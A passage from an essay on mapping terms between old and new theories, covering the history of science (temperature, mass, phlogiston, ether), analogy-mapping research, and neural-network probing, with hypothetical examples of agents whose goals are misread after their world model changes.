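None of these arguments is based on brevity. The closest is a footnote in which Dunkel and Hilbert call it "aesthetically displeasing" that Boltzmann's entropy needs an arbitrary constant to make the units work. The constant doesn't affect the calculated temperature. For the ten spins, a Python program that counts states uses "e==E" for Boltzmann's definition and "e<=E" for Gibbs's, so the two bridges have the same length.

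The critics have the better case for large systems, since one of the main uses of temperature is to predict which way heat will flow, and Gibbs's temperature fails to do this when most spins point up. But their choice can misdirect an agent whose goal refers to temperature. Suppose a designer tells an agent to make the ten spins as cold as possible, and the agent minimises Boltzmann's temperature. The lowest value, about −5.5, comes when the agent moves from five spins up to six. Spins in that state give up energy to any gas, however hot. Frenkel and Warren point out that heat flows from low 1/T to high 1/T, so "as cold as possible" should mean "as high a value of 1/T as possible". The agent would then turn all the spins down.

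### One term with many physical forms

Temperature takes different forms in different physical systems. In a gas it is 2⟨E⟩/3k, where ⟨E⟩ is the average translational kinetic energy of a molecule and k is Boltzmann's constant. For spins it is ε/(k ln(N₀/N₁)), where ε is the energy of an upward spin and N₀ and N₁ are the numbers pointing down and up. For radiation it is the fourth root of u/a, where u is the energy per unit volume and a is a constant. Philosophers call a property with several physical forms multiply realizable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Sklar thinks this is a problem for reducing thermodynamics, because no single molecular property matches temperature everywhere.

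Physicists accept all three formulas, although together they make a longer bridge. In Python they take about 9, 16 and 10 characters, or 280 bits, plus the conditions for when to use each. The gas formula alone takes 72 bits, so applying it to everything would score better on a measure that ignored wrong predictions. A two-part code also counts the bits needed to correct those predictions. Under that code the longer list would score better, because the corrections for magnets and light would soon exceed the 208 bits saved. The single formula 1/T = ∂S/∂E might score better still, since it covers all three cases if the new model already supplies the entropy.

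Pain has no known formula of this kind. Hilary Putnam suggested that humans and octopuses can both feel pain even though their brains are very different. Jerry Fodor and others inferred that no bridge law could identify pain with one kind of brain state. In *Neo-Nagelian reduction*, Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) argues that this multiple realizability doesn't prevent reduction, because a bridge law can list several physical states, each of which is enough for the old term to apply.

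For an agent whose goal is to prevent pain, the difficulty is deciding which clauses belong on the list. Thermometer readings would reveal the mistake if the agent left out a clause about magnets. But without a clause about octopuses, it could still predict everything an octopus does from the animal's nerves. The omission would add no errors to a two-part code, so the shorter list would give a shorter total description.

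## Did old scientific terms keep the reference the simplest mapping gives them?

Physicists still talk about temperature, whichever formula they attach to it. But new theories led chemists to give up phlogiston and physicists to give up the ether, and Einstein's relativity split Newton's mass into two quantities. For each of these old terms, we can list the possible modern referents, find the shortest mapping, and compare it with the mapping that historians and philosophers judge correct.

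### Description and causal history

On the descriptive account of reference, a term refers to whatever fits its users' description. When a detective used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, the name referred to the murderer. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis applies this account to the new terms a scientific theory introduces. Each refers to whatever plays the role the theory gives it, or to nothing if nothing comes close.

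On the causal account, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a term refers to the thing that people encountered or singled out when they introduced it. Later speakers inherit the reference, even if their beliefs about the thing are wrong.

The chemist John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. If "atom" had to fit everything Dalton believed about atoms, it named nothing. On the causal account, it named the particles responsible for the combining weights Dalton studied, and physicists have since learned to split those particles.

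The two accounts make opposite predictions about whether a term keeps its reference when scientists replace a theory. McDowell (2025) explains that most philosophers read Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, as a descriptivist. On that reading, a word whose definition changes no longer refers to the same thing, so we can't directly compare the old theory with the new one. On the causal account, the word keeps its reference. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, notes the standard complaints that the descriptivist account can't explain how a term goes on referring when the theory changes, while the causal account makes reference so easy that it can't explain why some terms fail to refer.

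The accounts also need different inputs. A bridge that maps a term to whatever best fits the old model's laws follows the descriptive account. The causal account needs a record of how people came to use the term, which may be missing from both models.

### Newton's mass

Relativity has two quantities that could be Newton's mass. Rest mass, m, is the mass of a body measured by someone moving with it. Relativistic mass, M, is the body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light. If v is the body's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, M = m/√(1 − v²). A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light.

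| Newtonian law | If mass is relativistic mass | If mass is rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False |
| A body has the same mass for every observer | False | True |
| A collision leaves the total mass unchanged | True | False |
| Force is mass times acceleration | True only for forces at right angles to the motion | False for moving bodies |

The collision law fails for rest mass when, for example, two lumps of 1 kilogram each meet head-on at 60% of the speed of light and stick together. Their rest masses add up to 2 kilograms before the collision, but the combined lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. The physicist Matt Strassler warns that anyone who treats relativity as Newton's physics plus relativistic mass will make all sorts of mistakes, and gives the force law as an example. (Strassler's page has the directions the wrong way round. The law holds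 for an electron circling in a magnetic field and fails for a force along the motion.)

According to Thayer Watkins of San José State University, we can either keep the formula for momentum and let mass vary, or keep the concept of mass and change the formula. We could also keep both the formula and the concept of mass by reinterpreting "velocity" as the distance a body covers per second on its own clock. But then distance equals velocity times time only if "time" also means time on that clock, whereas Newton's physics has a single time for everything.

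Description length doesn't settle whether the old term "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass, because two models that make the same predictions can give opposite results. In units where the speed of light is 1, a model that stores energy and momentum gives relativistic mass as "E" and rest mass as "(E*E-p*p)**.5", which is 12 characters longer in Python. A model that stores rest mass and velocity gives rest mass as "m" and relativistic mass as "m/(1-v*v)**.5", which is also 12 characters longer.

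Causal history doesn't settle which quantity the term referred to either. Newtonians weighed and timed slow bodies, for which the two quantities are almost equal. Even at the Earth's orbital speed, they differ by only about 5 parts in a billion.

Kuhn concluded, in a passage that appears in *Meaning spaces*, that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's refer to different things. Hartry Field disagreed in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Newtonians' "mass" does not determinately refer to either quantity but partially refers to both. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "A body has the same mass for every observer" are each neither true nor false, but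 joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, because each reading makes one of them false.

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, doubts that mass is an example of this, and cites a reply to Field by John Earman and Arthur Fine. Einstein came to prefer rest mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, translates a letter in which Einstein writes that relativistic mass has no clear definition. That is a good reason to use "mass" for rest mass now, but it doesn't show what Newtonians were referring to.

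The choice would matter to an agent whose designer knew only Newton's physics and told it to own as much mass as possible. If the agent measured relativistic mass, it could add 25% to the total by flying away from its possessions at 60% of the speed of light. On Field's view, "Buying iron adds mass" is true, while "Flying away adds mass" is neither true nor false. An agent that acted only on sentences true on both readings would buy iron.

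### Dephlogisticated air

Chemists in the eighteenth century explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. In their theory, burning wood gives its phlogiston to the air and leaves ash, and a heated metal does the same and leaves a powder called a calx. Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and obtained mercury and a gas in which things burned unusually well. He reasoned that the calx had become a metal by taking phlogiston from the air, so the remaining air must have lost its phlogiston. He called the gas, which we now call oxygen, "dephlogisticated air".

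Kitcher (1978), in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, considers what Priestley's term referred to. There are three main candidates.

| Mapping | What it adds to the dictionary | What happens to Priestley's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always nothing | No entry, since "phlogiston" already refers to nothing | Reports about the gas are not true |
| Always oxygen | One entry | Reports are true, but some of the reasoning is unintelligible |
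| Oxygen on some occasions, nothing on others | One entry and a rule for telling the occasions apart | Reports are true and the reasoning is intelligible |

The shortest mapping translates "dephlogisticated air" part by part, as air with the phlogiston removed. If phlogiston doesn't exist, the phrase then refers to no gas. But Priestley kept mice in the gas he called by that name, then breathed it himself and reported that "my breast felt peculiarly light and easy". It is hard to deny that he was describing the effects of oxygen.

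Replacing the term with "oxygen" throughout would make Priestley's report on the mice true, but it would break his argument about the calx. He would be concluding that the gas was oxygen from premises about phlogiston, which give no reason to think so. Kitcher relies on Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, under which a translator should make the connections between a speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings as much like our own as possible. The term referred to what the mice were breathing when Priestley described them, but when he argued from phlogiston theory it meant "air without phlogiston" and referred to nothing.

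The principle of charity favours the mapping that makes the most of a speaker's claims true. If "dephlogisticated air" always referred to oxygen, Priestley's conclusion that the gas was dephlogisticated air would be true, whereas Kitcher counts it as a mistake. Charity would therefore favour the oxygen-only mapping over Kitcher's, as brevity would, and both seem to get Priestley wrong.

Kitcher illustrates the shift in reference with a millionaire, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impersonator to live among neighbours who have only read about her. The name refers to the millionaire when a neighbour promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, but to the impersonator when another neighbour says that Eustacia has invited them skiing. The neighbours don't notice the ambiguity because they think there is only one woman.

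Suppose Priestley used the term 1,000 times, and 100 of those uses referred to nothing. Marking those 100 individually would add about 469 bits to the mapping. Kitcher instead gives a general rule, that a use of a term refers to whatever best explains why the speaker said it. The rule is short and covers every term, but applying it requires a detailed account of what Priestley did and thought. Kitcher concludes that we can't reconstruct a theorist's language by reconstructing only the language of the theory. A bridge computed from the two chemical theories alone would lack the facts about Priestley that the rule needs, such as his experiments with mice.

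It is also hard to tell what a particular use of a term refers to. Priestley could have written a single sentence saying that he had breathed the gas and that it was pure because it lacked phlogiston. Kitcher admits that two explanations may sometimes fit equally well. Even then, we can usually name the few things a term might refer to, which is enough to compare the theories.

Other phrases have to be translated as a whole. Phlogiston chemists ranked metals by how easily they burned and called one "richer in phlogiston" than another. Kitcher translates this phrase as "has a greater affinity for oxygen", which makes many of the rankings true even though "phlogiston" on its own usually refers to nothing. For a time, Priestley believed that hydrogen was phlogiston, so some of his later uses of "phlogiston" refer to hydrogen.

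Priestley could not have avoided the problem by being more careful. If he had invented a new name for the gas, he would still have had to assume that the next sample from heated calx was the same gas. Every useful term depends on the assumption that different ways of picking something out lead to the same thing.

Newton's term "mass" also depended on such an assumption. So did "old cell 500" in the corridor, since counting from either wall led to the same cell until the agent discovered the extra one.

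### The ether and the electromagnetic field

Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a vibration in the ether, a medium that filled all of space. Their theory was very successful. For example, Augustin Fresnel's version implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a round disc, and experiments confirmed that it does. Modern physics has no such medium, but it has the electromagnetic field, which carries light without being made of matter.

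Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the ether to argue against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Many realists hold that the central terms of such theories must refer, but "ether" apparently didn't. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg's *In Defense of Convergent Realism* (1982) replied that a realist can take a term to refer to whatever plays the causal role the theory gave it. On this view, "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, because the field does what physicists thought the ether did.

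This mapping is short because it replaces one term with another. Mapping "ether", or any other term, to nothing is even shorter, so a rule based on length needs some way to count the truths that such a mapping would lose.

Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, objects that reference by causal role makes it too easy for a term to refer. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy things by their natural place, Descartes by whirlpools of matter, and Newton by an attraction between bodies. All three explained the same phenomenon, but Aristotle and Descartes were hardly referring to Newton's force. Laudan argues that Hardin and Rosenberg confuse the problem a theory addresses with the things the theory posits to solve it.

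The mapping can also preserve a word but make the questions people asked with it meaningless. In the 1880s, physicists tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether. If "ether" means the electromagnetic field, their question has no answer, because the field has no state of rest to measure the speed against.

Kitcher later applied his treatment of phlogiston to light, as Stanford (2003) describes in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*. On Kitcher's account, Fresnel's term "light wave" referred to nothing when he used it for a vibration of the ether's molecules, but it referred to electromagnetic waves when he meant light, whatever it turned out to be. Here again, the more plausible mapping is longer than a word-for-word one.

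### Choosing with hindsight

The philosopher Stathis Psillos tried to make the causal account stricter. In his version, a term refers only to something that fits its "core causal description", which contains only what a thing needs to play the term's causal role. Phlogiston had to be something that burning releases, and nothing fits that description. For Psillos, the ether had to carry light waves but didn't have to be material, so the electromagnetic field qualifies.

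Stanford suspects that modern physics influenced Psillos's choice of core description. James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory gave us the electromagnetic field, insisted in 1873 that energy must be in a material medium while it travels between bodies. He would have included "material" in the core description of the ether, and under that description "ether" refers to nothing.

Maxwell was not unusual. Antoine Lavoisier found it difficult to conceive of heat without a special fluid. August Weismann argued that cells could differ only if each received a different part of the hereditary material, but nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes. Stanford concludes that scientists have been poor judges of which parts of the theories of their day were essential. To trust particular parts of today's theories, we would need a criterion that we can apply before those theories are replaced.

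Several replies try to supply one or to show that realists can manage without it.

- Chakravartty (2007) argues, in response to Stanford's later work, that a more selective realism would answer this kind of challenge.
- Saatsi (2005) defends realism about the properties that made a theory succeed, which different underlying things can have. Fresnel's ether and Maxwell's field could share such a property without being the same thing.
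- Hao argues that a causal description can be exactly true and survive a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. Adding those conditions makes the description longer.
- John Worrall argues that a theory's equations usually survive even when its objects don't. Stanford answers with Francis Galton's law of inheritance, in which the parents together contribute a half, the grandparents a quarter, and so on. Biologists can still recover those fractions as averages, but they no longer regard them as a basic feature of inheritance.

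Hindsight is less of a problem for an agent than for a realist, since the agent has the new model when it chooses a bridge. But a designer who specifies in advance what matters about a term has to do so without the new model, as Maxwell did. An agent that followed Maxwell's specification would conclude that there is no ether, while one that followed Psillos's would conclude that "ether" refers to the electromagnetic field. The difference comes from the specification, not the length of the bridge.

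The ether is also weak evidence for simplicity because philosophers judge the case in hindsight. If they say "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field partly because that matches modern physics neatly, their judgement already relies on simplicity. That judgement's agreement with a short mapping therefore can't show that short mappings preserve what people meant.

### A sample of famous cases

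None of the three cases shows that choosing the shortest mapping is enough to get a term's reference right. For mass, which mapping is shorter depends on which quantities the new model stores. For dephlogisticated air, Kitcher's longer mapping makes better sense of what Priestley wrote. For the ether, philosophers still disagree about the right answer, so we can't say whether the shortest mapping is correct.

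But philosophers discuss these cases because the translation is difficult. Kitcher mentions an easier case from the same chemistry. Henry Cavendish made "inflammable air" by pouring acid on metal and by passing steam over hot iron. Both methods gave hydrogen, so replacing the term with "hydrogen" works every time. Most words in an old chemistry book, such as "mercury" and "vinegar", can probably be translated just as simply.

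Laudan guesses that for every successful theory whose terms we think refer, there were half a dozen successful theories whose terms mostly don't, but he acknowledges that a proper test would require examining much more of the historical record. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses Stanford and other critics of realism of picking the episodes that suit them, and argues that even Stanford's episodes don't clearly favour the pessimistic reading.

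A fairer test of brevity would use terms drawn at random from old textbooks, with historians judging what each one referred to before anyone measured the mappings. The shortest mapping would probably turn out to be right much more often than these three cases suggest. A high average success rate could still mislead a designer whose goal depends on a term that the new theory has split.

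## Does matching relational structure pick better mappings than brevity?

An analogy maps one subject onto another, and people often agree about which mapping is right. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. The psychologist Dedre Gentner explains this agreement by how facts connect to one another, not by the length of the mapping. If the same rule works for world models, a designer could use it to choose between equally short bridges.

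### Relations before attributes

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, calls the familiar subject in an analogy the base and the subject it explains the target. In this theory, people pair objects in the base with objects in the target, usually one to one, and then carry statements across. They tend to drop attributes, which describe a single object, and keep relations, which connect two or more. They prefer relations that belong to a system held together by higher-order relations, which connect whole statements (for example, "A causes B"). Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle.

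In Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, electrons circle a nucleus. The analogy with the solar system pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron.

| Statement about the solar system | Carried over to the atom? |
|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | No, because it is an attribute |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | No, because it is isolated |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Yes |
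| The sun attracts the planet | Yes |
| The planet is at some distance from the sun | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Yes |

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" have the same form, so counting relations can't distinguish them. But mass, attraction, distance and motion constrain one another, and temperature is not part of that system. If the attraction between the sun and a planet weakened, the distance between them would grow, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

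The match is not perfect. In the solar system, mass determines both how strongly two bodies attract each other and how much each one accelerates. In the atom, charge determines the attraction and mass determines the acceleration. A one-to-one mapping can therefore preserve only one of the two roles, and a translator of Newton's "mass" faces a similar choice.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) turned the theory into a program in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*. In one of their examples, the base is a beaker of water connected by a pipe to a vial, and the target is a cup of warm coffee connected by a metal bar to an ice cube. In the base description, the pressure is greater in the beaker than in the vial, which causes water to flow. The beaker also has the greater diameter, and the water is a liquid with a flat top. In the target description, the coffee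 is hotter than the ice cube, heat flows through the bar, and the coffee is a liquid with a flat top. The target description doesn't include a cause for the heat flow.

The program works in five steps.

1. It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "greater" with "greater", and then pairs their arguments. Functions such as pressure and temperature may differ. This gives 14 candidate pairs, in which temperature matches both pressure and diameter.
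2. It records which pairs conflict. No item may have two partners, and if two statements correspond, their arguments must correspond too.
3. It merges compatible pairs into the largest consistent mappings, starting with pairs that belong to the same connected structure in the base. The pressure difference and the flow both fall under "cause", so their matches merge.
4. It copies what is missing into the target. Here it infers that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.
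5. It scores each mapping by adding up the evidence for its pairs.

The match between the two flows gets evidence of 0.5 for using the same relation, 0.4 because the arguments can match, and 0.3 because the statements are equally deep. The program combines these as 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.79. It then adds 80% of that total to the evidence for each pair of arguments, so a pair of objects gains more evidence when it sits beneath a larger structure.

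The best mapping, from pressure to temperature, scores 5.99. The mapping from diameter to temperature scores 3.94, and one that pairs water with coffee because both are liquids with flat tops scores 2.44.

The pressure and diameter matches get the same evidence. The gap of 2.05 comes entirely from the flow match and the two pairs of objects that only it supports, water with heat and pipe with bar. The flow match is also compatible with the diameter mapping, and if the program had merged them, the two mappings would have tied at 5.99. "Cause" adds nothing to the score because the target has no cause to match, so it affects the ranking only through the merging step.

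### The same mappings in bits

We can also measure these mappings by description length. Suppose a code uses 2 bits to name one of the four objects in a description and 3 bits to name one of the eight relations, attributes and functions. Pairing two objects then takes 4 bits, and choosing whether pressure or diameter corresponds to temperature takes 1. A two-part code also counts the target statements that the mapping doesn't supply. The flow takes 11 bits, the temperature difference 13, and each of the coffee's two attributes 5. (These figures leave out the few bits that mark which base statements carry over.)

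| Mapping | Engine's score | Map alone | Map plus missing statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to temperature, with the flow | 5.99 | 17 bits | 27 bits |
| Diameter to temperature | 3.94 | 9 bits | 30 bits |
| Water to coffee | 2.44 | 4 bits | 28 bits |

The mapping of water and coffee ranks first by map length alone, but the engine ranks it last. The engine's top mapping also comes first under the two-part code, but by only one bit, so a slightly different code could reverse the result.

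The two-part code can't choose between the winning mapping, which pairs pressure with temperature, and one that pairs diameter with temperature and also includes the flow, because both take 27 bits. Systematicity favours the pressure mapping because pressure is part of a causal system in the base, even though nobody has yet observed the corresponding cause in the target. If someone later added "the temperature difference causes the flow" to the target description, the pressure mapping would supply that statement, while the diameter mapping would need extra bits for it.

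The two methods can also disagree about isolated facts, where brevity requires more connectedness than the engine does. With eight objects in each description, pairing two new objects with their partners takes 12 bits, but a single two-place statement about them takes only 9, so the code would leave the pairs out unless they also helped with a second statement. The engine would include them anyway, because every consistent match raises its score.

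### What people choose and what they remember

Clement and Gentner (1989), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, tested whether people follow the systematicity principle. They wrote four pairs of passages about imaginary things. In one pair, creatures called Tams grind minerals from rock with their underbellies, and robots gather data from planets with probes. The robots sometimes stop using their probes and can't work on a new planet, and both facts match facts about the Tams, but only one also has a matching cause. In one version, the robots stop because they have used up the data in one place, just as the Tams use up the minerals. The reasons they can't move are different, since the robots' delicate probes wouldn't survive the flight, whereas a Tam's underbelly has adapted to one rock. In a second version, the reasons for not moving match and the reasons for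 stopping differ.

Of 48 students, half read both passages and rated how well each fact supported the analogy on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the fact with the shared cause 6.28 on average and the other fact 4.88. The other half read only the robot passage and rated how important each fact was to it. Their ratings for the two facts were almost equal, at 5.22 and 5.31.

In a second experiment with 32 students, Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the target and asked the students for a prediction. Students who had read both passages predicted the fact with the shared cause 53% of the time and the other fact 12% of the time. Those who had read only the target predicted each fact 12% of the time.

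This is good evidence that people care about connections between facts, but it doesn't distinguish systematicity from compression. Both facts use the same pairs of objects, so neither makes the map longer, and a shared cause lets more of one passage be derived from the other.

People are much worse at finding such analogies in memory. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, gave 30 students 32 stories to read. About a week later, the students read 18 new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. In one of the original stories, a hawk gives a hunter some feathers, and he then promises not to shoot at hawks. In the analogous new story, a country sells computers to an enemy, which then promises not to attack. In the story with only a surface match, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers and is then shot with an arrow that carries them.

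| Type of match | Rated soundness, 1 to 5 | Old stories recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Same events and same plot, different characters | 4.40 | 44% |
| Same events and similar characters, different plot | 2.80 | 78% |
| Same events only | 2.74 | 25% |

The instructions for rating soundness had warned students against superficial resemblances, which may have lowered the ratings for surface matches. Gentner and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the instructions for their next experiment. The warning can't explain the recall results, because the students did the recall task first. A designer's search for bridges may turn up mostly candidates that look familiar, and a good ranking rule can't select a bridge that the search never found.

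### Analogy as compression

The computer scientist Antoine Cornuéjols proposed in the 1990s that the best analogy is the one that gives the shortest joint description of the two cases. This description contains a model of the first case, the first case given that model, the changes that turn the model into one for the second case, and the second case given the changed model. It is a two-part code for each case, except that the second model is encoded only by its differences from the first.

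Pierre-Alexandre Murena, Cornuéjols and Jean-Louis Dessalles later applied the idea to letter puzzles of the kind Douglas Hofstadter popularized. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people answer "ijl", using the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives "ijd". In a language with an instruction for "next letter", the first rule is shorter, because the second has to name a letter, which takes 4.7 bits. In a language without alphabetical order, the first rule needs a table of 25 successors, which takes about 118 bits, so the rule that gives "ijd" is shorter.

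So compression gives the answer people expect when the language contains the concepts people use. Murena and colleagues also applied the approach to word endings, where the task is to find a fourth word that relates to the third as the second relates to the first. Someone still has to choose the operations that the program uses to build its rules.

### Who writes the descriptions?

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter made a similar criticism of the Structure-Mapping Engine. They argued that the hard part of seeing that an atom is like the solar system is deciding which facts matter and how to express them. The people who wrote the engine's inputs had already made those decisions.

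The inputs give some support to this criticism. The solar system description contains 12 expressions and the atom description contains nine. Both use the relation "attracts", although one attraction is gravitational and the other electrical. If the atom description had used a separate word for electrical attraction, the program's standard rules would not have matched the two. Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is sensitive to the form of its inputs. For example, it treats "the block is red" differently from "the block's colour equals red" because the first is an attribute and the second is a relation.

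They also tested what happens when any relation may match any other. In the water example, the number of candidate pairs rose from 14 to 74, and four mappings tied for the best score. Two of them paired temperature with pressure and two paired it with diameter. One inference was that the coffee's being liquid is greater than the ice cube's diameter. Shared names for relations therefore do much to narrow the choice of mapping. De Blanc's structural fit score ignores the names of states, but it similarly relies on both models having the same actions and sensor readings.

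Kenneth Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied to the critics that a general matching process can work with whatever system builds the descriptions. Falkenhainer and colleagues had already used a standard vocabulary across their examples and taken some inputs from other programs. According to Gentner and Forbus (2025), other systems have computed most of the engine's inputs over the past two decades. One of these, CogSketch, analyses drawings. Together with the engine, it scored in the 61st percentile on Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns. This is a good answer to the suspicion that researchers tailor each input to get the result they want, but the mappings still depend on the description language, because the people who build the other systems choose which relations those systems can express.

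Such a choice can matter in the long corridor. A one-to-one mapping can't merge two cells, so it has to leave one of the 1,001 new cells without a partner. Leaving out an interior cell breaks two of the old corridor's 2,000 moves, one in each direction across the gap, while leaving out the new cell at the right wall breaks only the step into the wall. Counting preserved moves therefore favours leaving out an end cell. If the sensor's "right end" reading is an attribute and the mapping ignores it, an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end may stop one cell short.

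If the designer instead writes that reading as a relation between the cell and the wall, leaving out an end cell also breaks two statements, and all 1,001 mappings tie. Under either description, old cell 500 may become new cell 500 or 501, so matching structure doesn't settle the case that brevity left open.

### Moving a robot's plan to a kitchen

Analogies pair things that play the same role, which may not be what a designer wants. Someone who wanted water in the vial would not be satisfied with heat in the ice cube. But sometimes the designer does want something that plays the same role. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (Aguinaldo, Patterson and Regli, 2025) translates a plan for stacking blocks into a plan for a simulated kitchen, where stacking ingredients makes a sandwich.

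Their map runs from the kitchen's types and relations to those of the blocks, the same direction as a bridge from a new model to an old one. It has to be a functor, which means it preserves how relations connect. Every type needs a counterpart, each relation's counterpart must connect the counterparts of the types that relation connects, and following two relations in a row must match following their counterparts in a row. Once people have supplied the map, a program can use it to translate any plan written for the blocks without planning again.

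These rules exclude some bad maps before the robot moves. If bread corresponds to a block and a plate to the table, the kitchen relation "bread rests on plate" can't correspond to "block rests on block", because that relation ends at a block, which is the wrong type for a plate. But suppose both ingredients and blocks have the relations "directly above" and "directly below". A map that swaps "above" and "below" still connects the right types, so it can satisfy the rules and turn the sandwich upside down.

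Checking the finished plan might not reveal the mistake. Aguinaldo and colleagues count a transfer as valid if the translated plan reaches the translated goal, and they assume the map gives the goal an appropriate meaning in the kitchen. The swapped map turns both the plan and the goal upside down, so the plan still passes.

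## What do experiments on neural networks show about simple maps?

A trained neural network does not have the labelled relations that the Structure-Mapping Engine needs. Each layer has a hidden state, a list of numbers with one for each neuron, and nothing marks which numbers stand for a verb or a diamond. Researchers therefore learn the map from examples. They choose a family of maps, use a program to find the one that does best on training examples, and test it on new examples. A large enough family will contain a map that succeeds whatever the network represents, so what a success means depends on how flexible the maps could be.

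### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small program that reads a hidden state and predicts a label that people have supplied. For example, it might read the state that a language model computes for "walk" and output "verb". This does not necessarily show that the model represents parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that the probe may only have learned to recognise the word "walk" and attach the usual tag to it.

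Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each distinct word a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These tags played no part in the model's training, so any success at predicting them should come from the probe. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of neuron activations, were more selective than more flexible probes and about as accurate.

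The control also has problems. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best model for such a task just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective method, although another test in the paper pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't carry the information the control task requires. If a state identifies the word, a probe can learn the task by memorising which tag goes with each word.

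Newer work designs controls to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using only their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

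### Probes measured in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains one version of this measure, in which a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. As in a two-part code, a label takes fewer bits if the probe gave it a higher probability.

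Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe learns nothing from the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, so that each takes 0.152 bits. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If a second probe reaches the same accuracy only after 500 labels, its total is about 576 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

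This code doesn't include the probe's parameters, so nobody has to choose how precisely to round them. But the total depends on the type of probe and how it learns, so choosing these takes the place of choosing a description language.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the two methods. A good probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the control labels. According to the paper, even a probe that passes both tests shows only that a concept can be read from the hidden states, not that the network uses it.

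### Swapping part of a hidden state

Causal abstraction changes a network's hidden state in the middle of a run to test whether the network uses what a map finds. Suppose the task is to look at two pairs of items and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm has a variable that records whether the left pair matches. For the input AA, BC, this variable is true, the right pair doesn't match, and the answer is "no". If we replace the variable's value with the one it has for a second input, DE, FF, it becomes false and the answer changes to "yes".

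Researchers make the same swap in a network using an alignment map, which converts the hidden state into an equally long list of new numbers and can convert it back. They assign some of the new numbers to the algorithm's variable, replace those numbers with the ones from the second input, convert the list back and run the rest of the network. The map's score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Training adjusts the map to raise this score.

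Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for its task if the map between them can be as complicated as we like.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs give different hidden states.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
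- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The hidden state still identifies the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then select a state that makes the network produce that output. The map does the computing, as it did for the wristwatch that "ran" a simulation.

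### Aligning untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. To test whether training finds one, Sutter and colleagues fitted three kinds of map to a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned the task with two pairs. The simplest map assigned individual neurons to variables. The linear map could first rotate the hidden state, so that a variable could correspond to a combination of neurons. The nonlinear map was a small neural network.

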